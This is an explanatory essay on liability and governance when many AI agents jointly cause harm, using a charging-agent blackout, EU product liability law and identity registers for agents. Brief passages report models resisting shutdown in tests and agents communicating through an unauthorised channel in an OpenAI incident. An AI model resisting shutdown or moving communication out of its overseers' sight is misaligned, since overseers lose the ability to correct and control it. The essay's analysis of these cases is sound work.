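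The grid company is easier to sue, since it set the prices and knew the transformer's limit. It might reply that it couldn't foresee how 100 agents would respond. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, an article on American negligence law, argues that developers of AI agents shouldn't escape liability just because the exact path to the harm was new or obscure. The same argument applies to the company, which could have expected cheap hours to attract a lot of cars even if it couldn't predict each agent's reasoning.

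Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, sorts cases by how a user and an AI system interact. The system may drift away from what the user chose, act purely as a tool, or plan together with the user. The charging agents come closest to tools, and Yao would leave such cases to existing law on defective products and inadequate warnings.

### Product liability

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, explicitly covers software and applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. The resident would have to prove that a maker's product was defective and that the defect caused the injury, but not that the maker was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

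An agent can meet its own specification and still be defective, because the specification may be unsafe. The directive also requires courts to consider the foreseeable effects of other products likely to be used with the agent. The resident could argue that an agent sold to whole streets should vary its starting times. The maker could reply that its agent is safe on any street where no more than 42 cars charge at once, and that protecting the transformer is the grid company's job. The directive is too new for courts to have settled this.

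Proving causation may depend on the maker's market share. If a maker supplied ten of the agents, the load without their cars would still have been 730 kW, and the blackout would still have happened. If it supplied 58, the load would have been 394 kW and there would have been no blackout. Unless the court follows the reasoning about the car on the mountain, ten small makers could escape liability for the same design that would make one large maker liable.

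The directive does make some things easier to prove. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence. They can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant has shown that the defect or link is likely. The company can try to rebut the presumption. If several companies are liable for the same damage, the resident can claim full compensation from any one of them.

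Harm that an agent causes during internal testing may fall outside the directive, because the product is not yet on the market or in service. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that recent incidents, including some during testing, have intensified the European debate about liability. The EU withdrew its proposal for a separate AI Liability Directive, which would have made negligence claims easier to prove.

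### Which rules cover interaction

Four sets of rules and proposals deal with agents in different ways:

| Rules | Status | Main content | Interaction between agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force, with many duties delayed | Duties for providers and deployers of high-risk systems | Providers have to consider other AI systems |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Covers products from December 2026 | Makers pay for harm caused by defects | Courts consider products used together |
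| Singapore's framework for agentic AI | Voluntary, published in January 2026 | Advice for organisations that use agents | Recommends testing agents together |
| SAFE AI Act | US discussion draft | Developers pay for unintended harm to third parties | Covers each developer's own models |

Under the EU AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must manage the system's risks, document how it works and design it so that people can oversee it. The documentation must describe how the system interacts with other AI systems, and when monitoring the system after release, the provider must analyse these interactions "where relevant". The deployer must follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system and keep its logs for at least six months. Medsker and Virmani (2026), in *The accountability vacuum*, point out that meaningful enforcement has been delayed until 2027–2028. Even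 then, most of these duties wouldn't apply to the street, for the same reasons that the Act's impact assessments probably wouldn't cover its agents.

Singapore's framework advises organisations to limit what an agent can reach before deploying it, make people accountable for it, apply technical controls and help users act responsibly. It has the most direct advice on teams of agents, but it is written for an organisation that can test the whole team. The street's agents come from many households, none of which could test them all together.

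The American draft would help the resident more than ordinary negligence law if one developer's model caused the harm. It would not by itself settle how several developers should share the cost of harm their models caused together. According to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026), Representative Lori Trahan has also proposed the CLAIM Act, a bill meant to help third parties sue AI developers.

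Both EU laws call for companies or courts to consider how one system interacts with others, but neither makes anyone responsible for keeping the combined behaviour of many companies' agents safe.

### How to count agents

These rules assume that an investigator can tell which agent did what. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes an imagined case from 2030 in which investigators cannot. A person lets an AI assistant improve a slow internet connection. The assistant starts 17 copies of itself, consults another company's model, sends out some cheap open-source agents and works with the smart speaker. Three months later, two FBI agents arrive because the home network has been using a defence contractor's connection. The cheap agents no longer exist, and nobody recognises the copy that approved the change.

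There are several ways to count the agents in this story. Variengien (2026), in *Human organisations as an intuition pump for AI's unit of agency*, notes that "an AI" can mean a model's weights (the numbers learned in training), one running copy, or a persona that several models share, and suggests thinking of coordinated groups of copies as organisations instead. An agent can also change piece by piece, with a new model one month and new instructions the next, until nothing of the original remains.

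Arbel and colleagues distinguish two kinds of identity. Thin identity connects an agent's actions to the people behind it, much as banks must identify their customers. Thick identity separates agents from one another by their goals, so that a penalty reaches the agent that misbehaved.

They explain thick identity with identical twins, Anna and Betty. Whenever either twin does something wrong, Anna gets the blame. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna won't deter Betty. If the twins care only that at least one of them succeeds, punishing one won't deter either, and they should count as a single agent. Likewise, whether copies of a model count as one agent or several depends on whether they share goals.

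Arbel and colleagues cite tests in which some models resisted being shut down, and resisted more when they were told in their instructions that the computer held the only copy of them. This suggests that switching off one copy of a model may not work as a penalty if other copies keep running, but the tests were not about legal penalties.

### Companies run by AI agents

Arbel and colleagues propose a new legal entity, the algorithmic corporation or A-corp, which humans would own and AI agents would run. It could own property, make contracts, and sue or be sued. A public register would list its owners and its digital keys, and another party could check an agent's credentials in a fraction of a second. The register could also show the limits of an agent's authority, for example that it may commit the A-corp to spending up to $10,000.

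The owners' names would provide thin identity. Thick identity is supposed to emerge because agents need money and computing power to achieve anything. An agent in charge of an A-corp's assets would share control only with agents that had similar goals, and an A-corp that chose badly would run out of money. The survivors would behave like coherent agents and avoid causing harm for which they might have to pay damages.

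This argument relies on courts catching the harm. Competition removes an A-corp that wastes its own money, but not one that profits by shifting costs to strangers. An owner could also give an A-corp too little money to pay for an accident. Arbel and colleagues accept that market pressure won't be enough, since a pedestrian hit by a self-driving vehicle never chose to deal with its operator. They want registration to become compulsory. They also built an online simulation in which readers can test how language models respond to legal incentives, but no A-corp is in operation to learn from.

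Less ambitious proposals stop at thin identity. In *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), Alan Chan and colleagues proposed identifiers for individual running copies of AI systems, linked to information that others may need before dealing with those copies. Törnberg wants identifiable people or organisations to be accountable, with records of what agents did and which models they ran on. This makes sense because an agent can disappear while its operator remains.

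On the street, a register would identify all 100 agents and their owners within seconds, but the resident would still not find a careless household, because none had been careless. A register helps when one agent did something wrong and nobody knows whose it was. When the result is joint, someone also has to decide which party should have prevented it.

### A named owner for each agent

One option is to hold a named person or company responsible for whatever their agent does. Shruti Rajagopalan, in an abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), points out that the law has recognised non-human persons, including corporations, Hindu idols and rivers, for two thousand years, and that they have always acted through human officeholders whom the law could find, question, prosecute and replace. This precedent is also an argument against the A-corp, which has human owners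 but non-human managers.

Medsker and Virmani add that calling a system "autonomous" can hide human decisions. If an agent deletes a company's live systems, people have already decided what it can access, how to train it and where to use it. Naming an owner gives investigators a place to start looking for those decisions.

However, an owner may have no real control over the whole system. Each household on the street could switch off its own charger but could neither see the load nor pause the others. Blaming one household would make it a scapegoat, or what Elish calls a moral crumple zone. Some agents may even be beyond their owner's control. *Sovereign Agents* (Hu and Rong, 2026) describes agents that nobody can override, which run on decentralised computer networks and can hold their own resources.

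Separating compensation from blame would reduce this problem. Every household could pay into an insurance fund that compensated the resident without proof that anyone was careless. The fund would do little to prevent the next blackout unless the premium depended on when the cars charged. Blame or a fine should depend on whether the person named as responsible had the information and the power to act.

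### The designer of the orchestration

Another option is to hold the designer of the orchestration responsible. Orchestration is the arrangement that divides tasks among agents and passes their work along, so its designer can change how the agents interact. Srinivasan and colleagues made their teams safer by adding a safety lead and a written specification, without retraining any model. Under this option, an insurer that runs a chain of claims agents could answer for the chain even if every agent passed its own tests.

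Software design can also control agents more strongly than the threat of a lawsuit. Desai and Riedl (2026) argue that common ways of building software address several of agency law's concerns, arguably better than the law would discipline a human agent. For example, if a charger physically cannot run outside its slot, no incentive is needed to make it comply. Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* (2026) is less optimistic about conventional remedies such as incentives and monitoring, because AI agents can make uninterpretable decisions at great speed and scale.

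This option hardly covers agents that nobody arranged. On the night of the blackout, the grid company's prices worked like a schedule, but the company could claim that it had only published information. A strict rule might even discourage coordination. If the company became liable for assigning slots, but not for publishing prices and ignoring the results, its lawyers might advise it to keep publishing prices. The duty should therefore fall on whoever could reasonably have coordinated the agents, including a company that chose not to.

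Agents can also organise themselves. Törnberg recounts that in the OpenAI incident of July 2026, agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an unauthorised channel they had discovered. OpenAI ran all the agents, so it was clear which company had to answer for them. If they had belonged to 1,200 different people, no single company would have had to answer for them all.

### The shared environment

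Bariach and Law (2026), in *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms*, call for more attention to the conditions in which agents meet. They imagine 100 fishing boats that hear a radio warning about whales. Ninety turn back, and the other ten come home with a full catch. The next time, fewer captains may heed the warning. Training more agents to turn back would help, but it would not remove the reward for ignoring the warning.

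*Agents in a Tangled Bank* draws on environmental law to make a related case for regulating the whole system as well as each agent. On the street, the shared environment is the transformer, the prices and the terms of connection. A regulator could require the grid company to keep the load below 400 kW, whatever agents the households use. This would work even if agents were copied or replaced overnight, because nobody would have to count them.

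Somebody still has to govern the environment, and whoever does may be biased or act in their own interest. Baronchelli expects a few large platforms to govern their own agents tightly, with nobody able to settle disputes between platforms. He prefers the example of markets, where different institutions hold different powers. The computer scientist Virgilio Almeida and two coauthors also favour several centres of authority, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Governing AI Agents with Democratic 'Algorithmic Institutions'* (2026). But with several authorities, it can again be unclear who should act when something goes wrong.

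### Seven principles for institutions

Törnberg offers the most detailed proposal for such institutions. The examples from the street are additions:

| Principle | Possible rule on the street |
|---|---|
| Those who use a shared resource contribute to it | A household that takes a cheap slot waits on another night |
| Authority is accountable and open to challenge | Residents can appeal against the allocation of slots |
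| Separate bodies perform conflicting functions | The company selling electricity doesn't certify the transformer |
| Judgements are independent | Two forecasts of the load come from different models |
| Criticism leads to correction | The company must answer reports of a faulty schedule |
| People set the goals and agents choose the means | Residents give the ventilator priority, and agents plan around it |
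| Rules change with experience | The company compares rules across streets and revises them |

Törnberg's examples come from science. In a journal for AI researchers, operators would earn credits by reviewing papers and spend them when they submit their own. Reviewers would come from different operators and, where possible, run on different kinds of model, because agreement among five copies of one model is little more evidence than one opinion. They would record their opinions before seeing anyone else's.

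Each rule can go wrong. Credits may encourage superficial reviews, and choosing editors by past performance may concentrate power in a few of them. Openness makes agents accountable but can help them coordinate without permission. Törnberg therefore treats the principles as hypotheses. Researchers can test them by putting identical groups of agents under different rules, which isn't possible with human societies, and comparing what the groups achieve and whether they keep to human goals.

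Törnberg has set up a journal of this kind, MoltJournal, which applies five of the principles. Software can read its rules, and a public log records decisions. Operators remain accountable however often they replace their agents. Törnberg reports no results from it yet.

### Trading halts and air traffic

Stock exchanges and aviation have had rules for interacting parties for decades. American exchanges pause all trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 share index falls by 7%, and again at 13%. A fall of 20% ends trading for the day. The rule uses a quantity that everyone can measure, so nobody has to decide who caused the fall. The exchanges control access, so no trader can ignore the pause.

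A halt can also make matters worse. In January 2016, China introduced a pause in stock trading at 5% and a full stop at 7%. Because the limits were so close, traders had a reason to sell right after the pause, before the market closed. The limits ended trading early on two of the first four days, and the authorities then suspended the system. A rule for the street could fail in the same way if agents learned that a cut-off was coming and all charged before it.

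Aviation shows why authorities need an order of priority. Large airliners carry a system that detects a possible collision and tells one crew to climb and the other to descend. In 2002, when two aircraft were on a collision course over Überlingen in Germany, the system told one crew to climb, but the air traffic controller told them to descend, and they followed the controller. The other crew followed the system and also descended. The aircraft collided, killing 71 people. International rules now make clear that pilots must follow the system when it conflicts with the controller.

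These arrangements depend on known members, a shared measurement, records that investigators can obtain, and an authority that can act before harm is done. The street could meet all four conditions, because every charger has a grid connection and the company can install a meter and a cut-off. A purchasing agent that deals with unknown parties on the open internet has no equivalent of the exchange or the control tower. Its operator can limit what it spends and signs, but cannot pause the other agents it deals with.
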